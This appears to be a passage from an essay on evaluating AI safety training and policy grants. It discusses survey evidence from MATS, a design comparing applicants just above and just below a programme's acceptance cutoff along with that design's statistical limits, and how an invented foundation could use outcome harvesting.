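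Defenders said programmes were working against short timelines, and that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, had examined some of them in detail without publishing the results. A leader of MATS, one of the biggest programmes, cited a survey in which 78 per cent of respondents said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme. Critics answered that participants are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. They also asked whether employers would have filled the same jobs with equally good people.

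The evaluator proposed comparing the last applicants a programme accepted with the first it rejected, since the two groups should be very similar. For training programmes this is better than a harvest, which would mostly collect accounts from grateful graduates. However, with 60 people in each group and about 60 per cent of them finding jobs in the field, a study would reliably detect only a gap of at least 25 percentage points or so, so small programmes would have to pool their data. The comparison would also provide little information about the strongest applicants, who may produce most of a programme's value.

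The criticism had at least one quick result. ML4Good, another training programme, published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application, and said the post had nudged it to do so. This statement is useful evidence for a harvester because it comes from the organisation that changed and clearly identifies what influenced it.

Policy work offers no such line between accepted and rejected applicants, because there is only one European Union to lobby. A harvest is often the best evidence a committee can get there, provided the committee does not use the results to rank the grantees. The invented foundation could use the harvest to drop claims that failed, to question groups whose successes would probably have happened anyway, and to find work worth a closer study. Before the first interview, it should also promise grantees that it will not cut a grant just because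 a group reported its failures, since they will otherwise say little in answer to the third question.
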